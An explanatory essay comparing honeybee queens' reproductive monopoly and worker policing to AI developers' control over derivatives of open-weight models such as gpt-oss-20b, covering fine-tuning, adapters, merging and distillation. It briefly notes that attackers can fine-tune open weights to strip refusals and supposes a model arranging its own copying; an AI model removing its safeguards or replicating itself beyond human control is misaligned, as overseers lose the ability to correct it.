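# Open weights, third-party fine-tuning and the developer's control over AI reproduction

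## What a reproductive monopoly is, in a colony and in AI development

In a honeybee colony, one female, the queen, lays nearly all the eggs, while tens of thousands of other females collect food, nurse the young and clean the cells. Biologists call her position a reproductive monopoly, meaning that one member of a group produces all or nearly all of the next generation. AI development is roughly similar, in that a few companies and laboratories do nearly all the training of models from scratch, and many more people alter those models. If the original developers held a monopoly like the queen's, they would decide which new models come into existence and how those models behave. It is uncertain whether they do, because anyone who has a copy of a trained model can make new ones from it cheaply and without asking the developer.

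### Queens, workers and drones

A full honeybee colony has one queen, up to 65,000 workers, and drones, the males, which make up as much as 20% of its members, according to *SIMplyBee*, a paper on software that simulates bee populations. Queens and workers are both female, and a female larva can become either, depending on how the adult workers feed it. They raise a few larvae on royal jelly in special cells, and these become queens. The others get too little royal jelly and become workers. *Development of germline progenitors in larval queen honeybee ovaries* reports that each of a queen's ovaries has between 116 and 219 ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs form, while each of a worker's has fewer than ten.

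A queen mates early in life with about ten drones and stores their sperm for years. An egg she fertilizes has two sets of chromosomes and becomes a female, while an unfertilized egg has one set and becomes a male. Workers have ovaries but cannot mate, so they can have sons but no daughters. A worker therefore cannot add another worker or a future queen to the colony.

Workers of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, are an exception. When their colony has no queen, they regularly lay unfertilized eggs that become females. *A third-generation microsatellite-based linkage map of the honey bee, Apis mellifera* explains that two products of the egg's cell division fuse and restore the second set of chromosomes. Ants vary more than bees do. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) sorts 546 ant species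 by what offspring their workers are physically able to produce. Workers cannot produce daughters in about 89% of the species, since in 47% they can have only sons and in 42% they can have no offspring at all. In the other 11% they can have both sons and daughters.

Anatomy explains the honeybee queen's monopoly on daughters but not her near-monopoly on sons, which workers are able to produce but mostly don't. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, report that 0.01 to 0.1% of honeybee workers reproduce in a colony with a queen, or about 6 to 65 bees in a colony of 65,000 workers. In colonies that have lost their queen, about 40% of workers lay eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers attribute much of this difference to worker policing, in which workers attack egg-laying workers or destroy their eggs. Honeybee workers eat such eggs within hours, according to *Policing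 Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004). Biologists disagree about why workers do this. The main proposed explanations are colony efficiency and relatedness, meaning how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene by descent.

### Training a model from scratch

An AI model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. Whoever has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. For example, OpenAI released the language model gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 20.9 billion weights in a 12.8 GiB file and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory.

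OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b from scratch, first on trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and then in a second stage that taught it to reason step by step, use tools and refuse harmful requests. A model from which others can descend is called a base model. Engineers often use the term only for a model that hasn't gone through the second stage, but outsiders start from the released model, so this section traces descent from there.

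Training from scratch is the expensive step. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. OpenAI says gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer, which is a little over 210,000 hours, or about 24 years on a single chip. Leading models cost far more to develop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars each, growing about 3.5-fold a year. Few organisations can pay that, which is the main reason so few developers train leading base models.

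The barrier is much lower for small models. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training run for gpt-oss-20b would cost roughly $420,000, excluding staff, data and failed attempts, which a mid-sized company could afford. Developers' control over new base models is therefore strongest for the most capable ones. That control also depends on money, which an outsider may one day have, whereas ordinary worker honeybees never mate.

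### Altering a model that someone else trained

A derivative is a model made by altering or combining existing ones. The most familiar way to make one is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *Fine-tuning a Multilingual Reasoner with Hugging Face*, Beeching, Gallouédec and Tunstall download gpt-oss-20b from Hugging Face, a public site where people share models, and ask it in Spanish for the capital of Australia. The model reasons in English and answers in Spanish. They then train it on 1,000 examples with reasoning in several languages, including French, Spanish and German. Afterwards a user can choose the language the model reasons in, so it can reason in German about a Spanish question.

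The fine-tuning takes about 18 minutes on one H100, roughly 1/700,000 of the 210,000 hours used for the original training. Switching the reasoning language is a small change in a model that already handled those languages, and teaching it a new skill would take more data and more hours. But even a fine-tuning run a thousand times longer would use a small fraction of the original computing time.

Part of the saving comes from the adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the trainer adjusts while leaving the model's own weights frozen. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a block of weights W with m rows and n columns. LoRA adds to it the product of two narrow blocks, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns:

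W′ = W + BA

The trainer now has to learn r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. If m and n are both 2,880, the internal width of gpt-oss, and r is 8, the setting that Beeching and colleagues use, the trainer learns 46,080 numbers instead of about 8.3 million. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, says that fine-tuning with an adapter trains about 1% of gpt-oss's parameters. The share can be much smaller, because a trainer may attach the adapter to only some of the layers. edenlum's *gpt-oss-20b-p*, an adapter that a user published on Hugging Face, is a 16 MB file, which can hold fewer than 0.1% as many numbers as the model. To use an adapter, the user has to load it beside the base model or add it permanently into the base weights, as Beeching and colleagues do at the end of their tutorial. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that most of the generative models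 on Hugging Face, those that produce things such as text and images, rely on adapters.

Quantization stores weights with less precision, so a model needs less memory and runs on cheaper machines. OpenAI quantized gpt-oss before release, storing more than 90% of the weights at 4.25 bits each. If all the weights were stored in the common 16-bit format, the gpt-oss-20b file would be about 39 GiB, three times its actual size. Outsiders also quantize models that developers released in a more precise format. The rounding complicates the use of adapters, because a rounded weight plus an adapter's correction usually falls between the values the format allows. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reviews methods that constrain the adapter during training so that the sum lands on an allowed value.

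Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, without any new training data. A fine-tuned model has one parent and a merged model has several, which is how *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) tells the two apart. The parents have to be relatives. According to *Model Merging* (2026), all of them must be fine-tuned versions of the same base, and the experiments there drew on 27 models that descend from Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral. Someone could average two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b, one for reasoning in German and one for legal drafting, say. Averaging gpt-oss-20b with Mistral-7B would not work, because their weights differ in number and arrangement. (Engineers also speak of merging when they add an adapter into its base, but that operation involves a single parent.)

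Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. An outsider could ask gpt-oss-20b a hundred thousand questions and train a smaller model on the answers. The same procedure works on a model available only over the internet.

### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Except in distillation, what an outsider can do depends on what the developer hands over. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for download, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and the company could then neither add protections nor withdraw access. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety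 Research Priorities* (2026).

A fine-tuning service gives away much less than an open-weight release. The customer supplies examples, the provider trains one of its models on them, and the customer uses the result while the provider usually keeps the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes such a service and includes a notice that the company is winding it down. OpenAI closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, active customers can no longer start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, and existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. A provider that keeps the weights can thus prevent new descendants and eventually switch off existing ones, which OpenAI cannot do with the descendants of gpt-oss-20b.

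### Copying a model and reproducing one

A model reproduces when someone makes a new model that inherits its weights or behavior. Running another copy is not reproduction. When Beeching and colleagues download gpt-oss-20b and ask it about Australia, they are running the model that OpenAI trained, and a million such downloads would produce no new model. Their 18 minutes of training produces a new model that keeps nearly all of its parent's weights but differs in a way that they, rather than OpenAI, chose.

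Bees cannot copy themselves in this way. Each egg a queen lays carries a new mix of her genes, so more bees always means more variety. Models can increase in number without increasing in variety, and the developer's control over number and variety also differs. Copying spreads a model the developer has trained and tested, along with its flaws, while reproduction can add behavior the developer has never seen.

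Some cases are borderline. A user's prompt can change how a model answers, but it does not create a new model, because the weights stay the same. Quantization is meant to preserve behavior, but it changes the stored numbers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, quantized or merged. Sharing an architecture or code is not enough, which seems right, since a design contains nothing that the earlier model learned. The rule also excludes distilled models, because a student need not share any weights with its teacher. That suits a study that has to trace files, but it is too narrow for the question of who controls behavior. Distillation should count as reproduction, because the student learns to answer as its teacher does.

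A lineage consists of a base model and its derivatives, traced from parent to child, and can span several generations. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* traced 143 models back to Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some came from repeated merges and rounds of fine-tuning. The model with the most family links among them was a version trained to follow instructions. A worker bee's line can also continue if her son mates with a queen.

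### What the comparison leaves open

The worker is shut out of producing daughters but physically able to produce sons. Similarly, the outsider is shut out of producing leading base models but technically able to produce derivatives.

The resemblance may not hold beyond that point. Workers are the queen's daughters and depend on her colony to survive, while the people who fine-tune gpt-oss-20b have no such ties to OpenAI. Some writers prefer to compare fine-tuners to breeders, who choose which variants to multiply, or to treat the models as a wild population in which nobody chooses.

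Worker bees do little to weaken the queen's monopoly on reproduction, since few of them have sons and other workers eat most of the eggs they lay. Whether outsiders undo an AI developer's monopoly depends on how many derivatives they make, how far these depart from their parent models, and whether anyone can suppress them as workers do by eating eggs.

A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its makers intended. Population-level alignment is the same measure taken across all models in use, weighted by how much people use each. A single popular, badly behaved derivative of gpt-oss-20b could therefore lower it more than a thousand that nobody runs.

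## Evidence from insect colonies in which workers reproduce

Honeybee workers can have sons but almost never do. Since the 1980s biologists have offered two main explanations. One is that a worker passes on more of her genes when the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons. The other is that a colony gets less work done and raises fewer offspring when many workers lay eggs. Each explanation fits only some species of ants, bees and wasps, and in a few species the workers have most of the sons.

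### The relatedness calculation

A worker's relatedness to a male in her colony is the chance that he inherited a copy of a gene drawn at random from her. She has one set of chromosomes from the queen and one from her father, while a male has only the set from his mother. Her own son receives half of her genes, so her relatedness to him is 1/2. The queen's son is her brother. He shares the gene only if the worker got it from the queen and the queen also passed that copy to him. Each of these has a chance of 1/2, so her relatedness to him is 1/4.

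Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many drones the queen mated with. Two workers share the gene through the queen with a chance of 1/4, by the same reasoning. If the gene came from the first worker's father instead, the second worker has it only if the two have the same father. In that case she always has it, because a drone gives his single set of chromosomes to every daughter. Let k be the effective number of the queen's mates, defined so that 1/k is the chance that two workers have the same father. The relatedness between two workers is then 1/4 + 1/(2k). The second worker passes half of her genes to her son, so the first worker's relatedness to him is half of that:

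1/2 × (1/4 + 1/(2k)) = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

The effective number is lower than the actual number when some drones father more workers than others. If a queen mates with two drones and one of them fathers 90% of the workers, k is about 1.2.

| Effective number of mates (k) | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

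The last two columns are equal when 1/(4k) = 1/8, which gives k = 2. Below that value, a worker shares more genes with other workers' sons than with the queen's sons, so natural selection does not favor interfering when other workers lay. Above it, she shares more with the queen's sons, and selection favors workers that destroy other workers' eggs. Biologists often say that workers "prefer" one kind of male, as shorthand for this effect.

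A worker is related to her own sons by 1/2, whatever the queen does. Each worker would therefore gain by laying eggs, even in a colony where she also gains by stopping other workers from laying.

Honeybees are far above the switching point. *Mating Frequencies of Honey Bee Queens* estimated k from the genes of 1,089 workers in the northeastern United States and found that the averages for three groups of ten colonies ranged from 16 to 21. At those values, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is about 0.14, only slightly lower than at k = 10.

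According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, the biologist C. K. Starr first proposed this argument in 1984, and Ratnieks turned it into a genetic model in 1988. A year later Ratnieks and Visscher found that honeybee workers eat one another's eggs. The prediction came before the observation, which counts in the argument's favor, but honeybees are only one species.

### Comparisons across species

If relatedness decides who has sons, workers should have many sons in species whose queens mate once and few in species whose queens mate many times. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this on 50 species: 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps. They included only colonies with a queen, species whose workers have ovaries, and studies that used genetic markers to identify the males' mothers. Because closely related species often share traits inherited from a common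 ancestor, they compared differences between branches of the family tree instead of treating each species as separate evidence.

Across 50 species, there was no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons, and the weak trend ran opposite to the predicted direction (p = 0.13). In 72% of the species, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. Workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's sons in 43 of the 50 species, yet in 30 of those 43 they produced less than a tenth of the males.

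The test was limited because only seven species lay on the other side of the switching point, leaving little to compare the 43 with. Hammond and Keller calculated that they had a greater than 75% chance of detecting a large effect of relatedness, but they could have missed a weaker one.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks then carried out a larger comparison, which they summarize in their review. Across 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of adult males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they are more closely related to other workers' sons. In a subset of 48 species, workers also policed more often where relatedness favors it. Both results held after allowing for shared ancestry. According to teaching slides from the University of Sussex, the chance of so large a difference in male parentage arising by luck is one in ten billion.

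The hundredfold difference is good evidence that relatedness matters, but something else also keeps most workers from having sons. Queens produced about 86% of the males even in the species where, according to the relatedness argument, workers have no reason to stop one another from reproducing. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, who defend the relatedness explanation, accept that it leaves much of the variation between species unexplained.

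### The cost to the colony

Hammond and Keller's own explanation is efficiency. Workers that lay eggs spend time laying and fighting over rank instead of finding food and feeding the young. If many of them lay, the colony has more male larvae than it can raise. Workers may also replace eggs that would have become females with their own male eggs, because they cannot always tell the sex of an egg. A worker that stops others from laying helps the colony raise more young queens and males, who are all her relatives, and she gains this benefit however many times the queen mates.

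*Evolution of worker policing* (2016) compared the two effects in a mathematical model that follows a gene for policing through a population. It found that the relatedness argument fails when policing changes the colony's efficiency even slightly. If policing lowers efficiency a little, perhaps because workers eat some of the queen's eggs by mistake, the gene may fail to spread even when k is above 2. If policing raises efficiency a little, the gene can spread at k = 1. The European hornet *Vespa crabro* seems to be an example of the second case. Its queens usually mate once, but according to Hammond and Keller its workers police one another and all the males are the queen's sons.

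Queens of the Florida carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*, mate once, so workers should tolerate one another's eggs, and relatedness within a colony stays the same as the colony grows. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, gave eggs to workers in 15 colonies and counted how many survived for 24 hours. When the colonies had 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90% of the eggs laid by foreign workers survived. When they had more than 1,000 workers, the median was zero, while nearly all of the queen's own eggs survived. Relatedness therefore cannot account for the change.

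The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the efficiency explanation, which implies that policing should be strictest in small colonies because losing a worker's labor hurts them most. Moore and Liebig suggest that laying is so harmful at that stage that workers have no incentive to try, leaving nothing to police. They also offer a chemical explanation. Queens in large colonies coat their eggs with certain hydrocarbons, which made up a median of 34.7% of the surface hydrocarbons, against 3.4% on workers' eggs. The figure for young queens' eggs was only 11.5%, so a worker that destroyed eggs without the queen's chemicals would risk killing the queen's own offspring.

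Biologists have proposed other benefits of policing. In some species, the workers that destroy eggs then lay their own. Pirk and colleagues suggested that honeybee workers are just removing eggs that would never hatch, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject this because workers do not remove dead eggs that the queen laid. Workers' eggs can also generally develop, since colonies without a queen raise large numbers of males from them.

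### How policing reduces laying

Policing removes eggs directly, and over many generations it may also reduce the number of workers that try to lay. Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate how many would lay if nobody interfered. Suppose a colony has e workers that lay eggs and w that work. A worker who switches from work to laying gains the chance to replace an average male in the colony with her own son, and this gain shrinks as more workers lay. She costs the colony a share 1/w of its labor, so it raises fewer queens and males. The two effects balance when

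e/(e + w) = (r_s − r_m)/(r_f + r_s)

Here r_s is a worker's relatedness to her son, r_m to the average male in the colony and r_f to her sisters. In a large colony without policing, nearly all males are workers' sons. This doubles the weight given to a male's genetic contribution to later generations, so the relatedness values for males are twice those in the table above. A worker's relatedness to her son becomes 1, and her relatedness to other workers' sons equals her relatedness to her sisters, which is 0.3 for k = 10. The formula then gives 0.7/1.3, or 54% of workers laying. It gives 33% for k = 2 and 14% for k = 1.

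The honeybee figure is fairly close to the roughly 40% of workers that lay in colonies without a queen, but hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% or fewer that lay when a queen is present. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When resistance is useless*, argue that policing explains the gap. If other workers eat almost every egg a worker lays, she still loses the same amount of working time but gains almost nothing, so selection favors workers that don't lay.

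Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, tested this on nine wasp species and the honeybee. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates were better at killing those eggs. In colonies without queens, where policing stops, species with more closely related workers had fewer egg-laying workers, as the formula predicts. In colonies with queens, species with more closely related workers had more egg-laying workers, probably because policing is weaker in those species.

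Ten species is a small sample, and a comparison between species cannot by itself show that one trait caused another. But the reversal is hard to explain without policing, because workers are just as closely related after the queen dies as before.

### Species in which workers have many of the sons

Workers produce about 0.1% of the drones in an ordinary honeybee colony with a queen, according to an earlier measurement cited in *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* (Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues, 2016). The share seems to vary within the species. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* describes worker reproduction as small in European honeybees and significant in African ones.

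The bumblebee *Bombus wilmattae*, which lives in the mountains of southern Mexico and Guatemala, is close to the opposite extreme. In *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*, Huth-Schwarz, León and colleagues (2011) traced the mothers of 115 males from five colonies. A queen's sons carry only her genes, so a male that carries a gene variant from the queen's mate must be a worker's son. After correcting for workers' sons that inherited only the queen's variants, they estimated that workers produced 84.9% of the males. Between four and eight workers in each colony had sons, about 4% of workers in the four colonies where they could make the estimate.

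Relatedness is consistent with this result, since the queens had an average k of 1.2, but it does not explain why other bumblebees are so different. Queens of the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, also mate once. Huth-Schwarz and colleagues cite studies of this species in which 38% of workers laid eggs but the queen still produced 95.7% of the males, because few of the workers' eggs survived to adulthood. Workers' sons made up 5% of males in *Bombus ignitus* and 20% in *Bombus hypnorum*. Low k may allow workers to have sons, but their success depends on what the queen and other workers do to the eggs. The *B. wilmattae* study did not record behavior, so it cannot show why workers succeed in that species.

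Workers of the red honey ant of central Australia, *Melophorus bagoti*, have sons where, by the relatedness argument, they should not. Lecocq de Pletincx and Aron (2020), in *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)*, found an average k of 2.8 across 13 colonies. Only two of the colonies had males when collected, and both had a queen. In one, all 20 males tested were the queen's sons. In the other, 12 of 18 were workers' sons, although k was about 3.5 and workers were more closely related to the queen's sons (0.25) than to one another's (0.20).

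Lecocq de Pletincx and Aron suggest that workers may escape detection in a large nest with many separate chambers, that the queen's fertility may have been declining, or that policing may harm this species more than it helps. One colony is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations, but the genetic markers would have identified more than 99% of workers' sons, so the 12 are unlikely to be an error.

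*Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population* reports a similar exception in the Asian honeybee, *Apis cerana*. In one wild colony, more than 70% of the drones could not have been the queen's sons, and worker reproduction was the best explanation. The drones were also smaller than usual, which suggests that workers laid the eggs, because laying workers use the small cells meant for female larvae. The colony contained young worker larvae, which suggests that it had a queen until very recently.

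### When the queen is lost

Honeybee workers stop eating one another's eggs when their queen is gone and the colony cannot replace her. They activate their ovaries and raise a last batch of males. Their unfertilized eggs produce no females, so no new workers replace those that die, and the colony dies out. Until then it works less efficiently. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that the workers lay more eggs than the colony can raise and that the layers waste time fighting. The males can still mate with queens from other colonies, so raising them is the workers' last chance to pass on their genes.

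Red honey ant workers also lay eggs in colonies without queens. Lecocq de Pletincx and Aron tested 67 eggs from three such laboratory colonies, and every one was male and consistent with a worker mother. In all three colonies, workers with different fathers were laying, so reproduction had not passed from the queen to the daughters of a single father.

Colonies that stop policing also attract outsiders. Workers of *Apis cerana* and the dwarf honeybee, *Apis florea*, enter unrelated colonies that have lost their queens and lay eggs, which the residents no longer destroy. Bumblebee workers sometimes create the same opportunity to lay eggs by killing their own queen.

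### The Cape honeybee

The workers of all these species can have sons but not daughters. The exception is the Cape honeybee of far southern South Africa, whose workers' unfertilized eggs become females. Such a daughter has no father and is nearly a copy of her mother. Wallberg and colleagues report that more than 99% of the eggs of laying Cape workers develop this way, compared with fewer than 1% in other honeybees. Cape workers also have 10 to 20 egg tubes, while other workers have one to five. Those that live as parasites in other colonies give off a queen-like scent that holds back other workers' reproduction, and they live for three to five months instead of about six weeks.

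Cape bee workers rarely reproduce in their own colonies while the queen is present, except during swarming, when a colony splits and raises new queens. Workers are then the mothers of up to 10% of the young workers and 40 to 60% of the young queens. Most reproduction in the Cape bee's home range is still sexual, and the subspecies has persisted there.

The outcome was very different when Cape workers entered the colonies of a neighboring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Neumann and Pirk (2019), in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, describe how Cape workers get into a *scutellata* colony, develop ovaries and a queen-like scent, and lay eggs that become more Cape females. The host colony loses its queen, the parasites gradually take over, and the colony dies. Unlike an ordinary colony of laying workers, it has by then produced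 females that can invade other colonies.

Since 1990 these invasions have destroyed thousands of colonies a year. All the parasitic workers in the *scutellata* range are near-identical descendants of a single worker, and they now occupy about 275,000 square kilometers, an area larger than the United Kingdom. Cape workers differ genetically in how strongly they dominate others, and Neumann and Pirk attribute the success of one lineage to selection for the most dominant type.

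A few small genetic changes seem to have been enough to turn Cape bee workers into parasites that reproduce without a queen. Wallberg and colleagues compared the genomes of 10 Cape bees with those of 20 bees from two other African subspecies. The groups were very similar overall, and of about six million positions that vary, only 45 had one version in every Cape bee and another in all 20 of the other bees. The regions that differed most contain genes that may affect hormones, ovary development and the way chromosomes separate when an egg forms, but the study did not establish what each gene does.

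Host colonies have some defense against parasitic workers. Neumann and Pirk put young marked workers into four *scutellata* colonies of about 3,000 bees each: 50 from the parasitic clone, 50 ordinary Cape workers and 50 *scutellata* workers from an unrelated colony. They repeated the procedure with new bees 36 hours after the first trial. The average daily loss among the clonal workers doubled from 19.7% in the first trial to 39.4% in the second. In the second trial, the hosts removed more than 90% of the clonal workers within a day, while a Cape worker needs an average of 6.5 days to become able to reproduce.

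The hosts seem to learn to recognize the intruders, but they also removed harmless *scutellata* workers, at 13.8% a day in the first trial and 21.3% in the second. The trials used only four colonies, all small and with healthy queens. The continuing loss of thousands of colonies suggests that many hosts in the field fail to reject the parasites in time.

### Who enforces the monopoly

In a small colony, the queen can do much of the policing herself. The queen of the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* kills up to 70% of the eggs that her workers lay, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers. In a colony of thousands, a queen cannot practically police her workers directly, and her chemical signals become more important. In honeybees, the queen's scent limits the growth of workers' ovaries.

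Olejarz, Veller and Nowak (2017), in *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, modeled a gene that makes a queen suppress her workers' reproduction. Let p be the share of males that are the queen's sons without the gene and p′ the share with it, and let r and r′ be the rates at which the colony produces new queens and males. The gene spreads when

r′/r > 1 − (p′ − p)/(2 + p + p′)

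If the gene raises the queen's share of males from half to all, the right-hand side is 0.857, so the gene can spread even if it reduces the colony's output by up to 14%. The number of mates does not appear in the formula because a queen is more closely related to her sons (1/2) than to her workers' sons (1/4), however many drones she mates with.

A queen's signal may coerce her workers or serve their interests. Olejarz and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by whether a mutation that makes workers ignore the signal and lay eggs again would spread. If it would, the queen is coercing her workers; otherwise the signal is honest, and workers that respond to it pass on more genes than workers that ignore it. They report that experiments have supported both interpretations.

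Workers also control which females become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about 56% of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose, because a female is more closely related to her own offspring than to her sisters'. Only about 0.01% do, because adult workers decide which larvae get enough food to become queens. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, by contrast, raise queens and workers in identical sealed cells, so the adults cannot control a larva's development by feeding it differently. Up to 20% of the females become queens, as the calculation predicts when queens mate once. Workers then kill the surplus queens.

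Much of the enforcement in large colonies comes from workers that could reproduce, so a close parallel in AI would need outsiders who suppress one another's models. Enforcement also depends on workers recognizing which eggs to destroy. Parasitic Cape honeybee workers can lay eggs that *scutellata* workers leave alone, possibly because the eggs carry chemicals like those on a queen's eggs, and several such eggs may accumulate in a single cell.

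## Arguments over whether outsiders are like workers, breeders or a wild population

A worker honeybee can both work for the colony and reproduce by laying eggs. Running copies of gpt-oss-20b do the equivalent of the colony's work by answering questions, but they don't produce new versions of the model. People outside OpenAI do that when they fine-tune it, using a chip to compute new weights from the existing ones.

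### Assigning the roles

Comparing the developer to a queen, outsiders to workers and models to their eggs gets the proportions right, with a few mothers and limited reproduction by everyone else. The comparison fails on inheritance, because a queen's offspring carry her genes, while gpt-oss-20b carries nothing of OpenAI except the results of the company's training choices. The people who fine-tune it don't pass on any part of themselves either.

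If the base model is the queen and its running copies are the workers, the analogy fits inheritance, because weights do pass from a model to its derivatives. But the copies are identical to the base model and to one another, while honeybee workers whose queen has mated with ten drones have a relatedness of only 0.3. None of the copies can reproduce, and the people who fine-tune the model are no longer part of the colony but outside it, like beekeepers.

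Neither version accounts for rival developers. Each developer controls at most its own lineage. Unlike a worker bee, which cannot choose its queen, an outsider who dislikes the license or behavior of gpt-oss-20b can start from a Mistral or Alibaba model the same day.

Controlling who reproduces is also different from controlling what the offspring are like. Twyman and Gardner (2026) model insect colonies whose traits depend on the queen's genes alone, on the workers' genes alone, or on both. OpenAI and the fine-tuner share control over the traits of a fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's training gave it nearly all its knowledge, and the fine-tuner added, say, the habit of reasoning in German.

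### Reproduction that relies on outside machinery

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's account of reproduction fits models better than the colony analogy does. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) begins with three conditions: reproduction produces a new individual, particular earlier individuals are mainly responsible for it, and parents and offspring are of broadly the same kind. A fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b meets all three, because it is a separate model, gets most of its weights from the original, and is a language model like the original.

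Godfrey-Smith rejects the further rule that offspring must differ genetically from their parents. Under that rule, bacteria that divide without mutating would only be growing, yet populations of bacteria clearly evolve. His objection complicates the distinction between copying a model and reproducing one. A download matters for evolution because it makes one variant more common relative to others. But only making new models, as fine-tuning does, matters to the question of who decides which new behaviors come into existence.

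A downloaded model resembles a plant cutting. Every Red Delicious apple tree derives from a single tree in Iowa. Pinot meunier, a grape used in champagne, has a mutation in only one of the three cell layers at its growing tips. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for hundreds of years, and each cutting carries the mutated layer along with the other two. Similarly, someone who shares an adapter with its frozen base model passes on an altered part alongside an unaltered one.

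Unlike a plant grown from a cutting, a new model contains no piece of its parent, since a computer writes its weights afresh. Retroviruses, such as HIV, reproduce in a similar way. They insert their genetic sequence into a cell's DNA, and the cell then makes every part of the new virus particles. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, because the parent determines the form of its offspring without contributing matter. He uses the broader term scaffolded reproduction for anything that depends on elaborate machinery outside itself to reproduce. AI models are scaffolded reproducers, whereas the bees in a honeybee colony have reproductive machinery of their own, even if most of them hardly use it.

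Distillation is a harder case. Godfrey-Smith discusses prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins of the same kind to misfold. A prion changes the other protein's shape but doesn't create the protein, so Godfrey-Smith doubts that this is reproduction. A small new model trained entirely on answers from gpt-oss-20b is something like its offspring, but using a few hundred of those answers to adjust the tone of an existing Mistral model only changes the Mistral model. The word "reproduction" fits better the more of a model's behavior comes from the model that supplied the answers.

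Writers disagree about whether reliance on humans prevents models from evolving. According to *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, computers cannot evolve to succeed us unless they learn to replicate without any human intervention. Turtel argues in *Darwin’s LLMs* that dependence is no barrier, since viruses depend on their hosts and evolve faster than most cellular life. He argues that language models already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin’s three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce more than others. On Hugging Face, for example, the most popular models have millions of downloads and the least popular have none.

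Godfrey-Smith's treatment of retroviruses supports Turtel, since viruses evolve even though they depend on another organism's machinery. But an infected cell doesn't choose which viruses to make, while a person who copies a model usually wants something from it. The disagreement is therefore about how far the people who copy models also choose which ones get copied.

Dependence on outside machinery can also be temporary. Bourrat's *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* describes how reproduction that a structure in the environment at first imposes can later come under the control of the things that reproduce. A model that arranged its own copying would be making that kind of change.

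### Bottleneck, germ line and integration

Some reproducing things, such as animals and insect colonies, are made of parts that can also reproduce. Godfrey-Smith compares them on three scales. The bottleneck is how far the collective narrows between generations, for example to a single fertilized egg. The germ line is how far reproduction is limited to specialized parts, as in mammals, where a liver cell cannot found a new animal. Integration is how much the parts depend on one another, divide labor and form a bounded whole. A human scores high on all three scales, and a herd of buffalo scores low.

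Godfrey-Smith was writing about organisms, so the ratings for AI lineages below extend his scales to cases he did not consider.

| Collective | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Narrow: workers descend from one queen and her mates | Strong: workers have few sons and no daughters | High |
| Lineage with closed weights | Narrow: one set of weights | Strong: only the developer's copies have descendants | Low |
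| Lineage with open weights | Narrow at release, wider after merging | Absent: any copy can have descendants | Low |

The largest difference between the two AI lineages is in the germ line, the copies that can have descendants. When a company keeps its weights private, the copies on its servers are like body cells. They work, but what happens to them affects later models only if the company uses it. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b, every downloaded copy became a possible parent. An open lineage is therefore more like a strawberry plant, whose runners can take root and send out their own, than like a honeybee colony.

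Fine-tuning services fall between the two, because outsiders choose what the variants learn while the provider still controls which of them have descendants.

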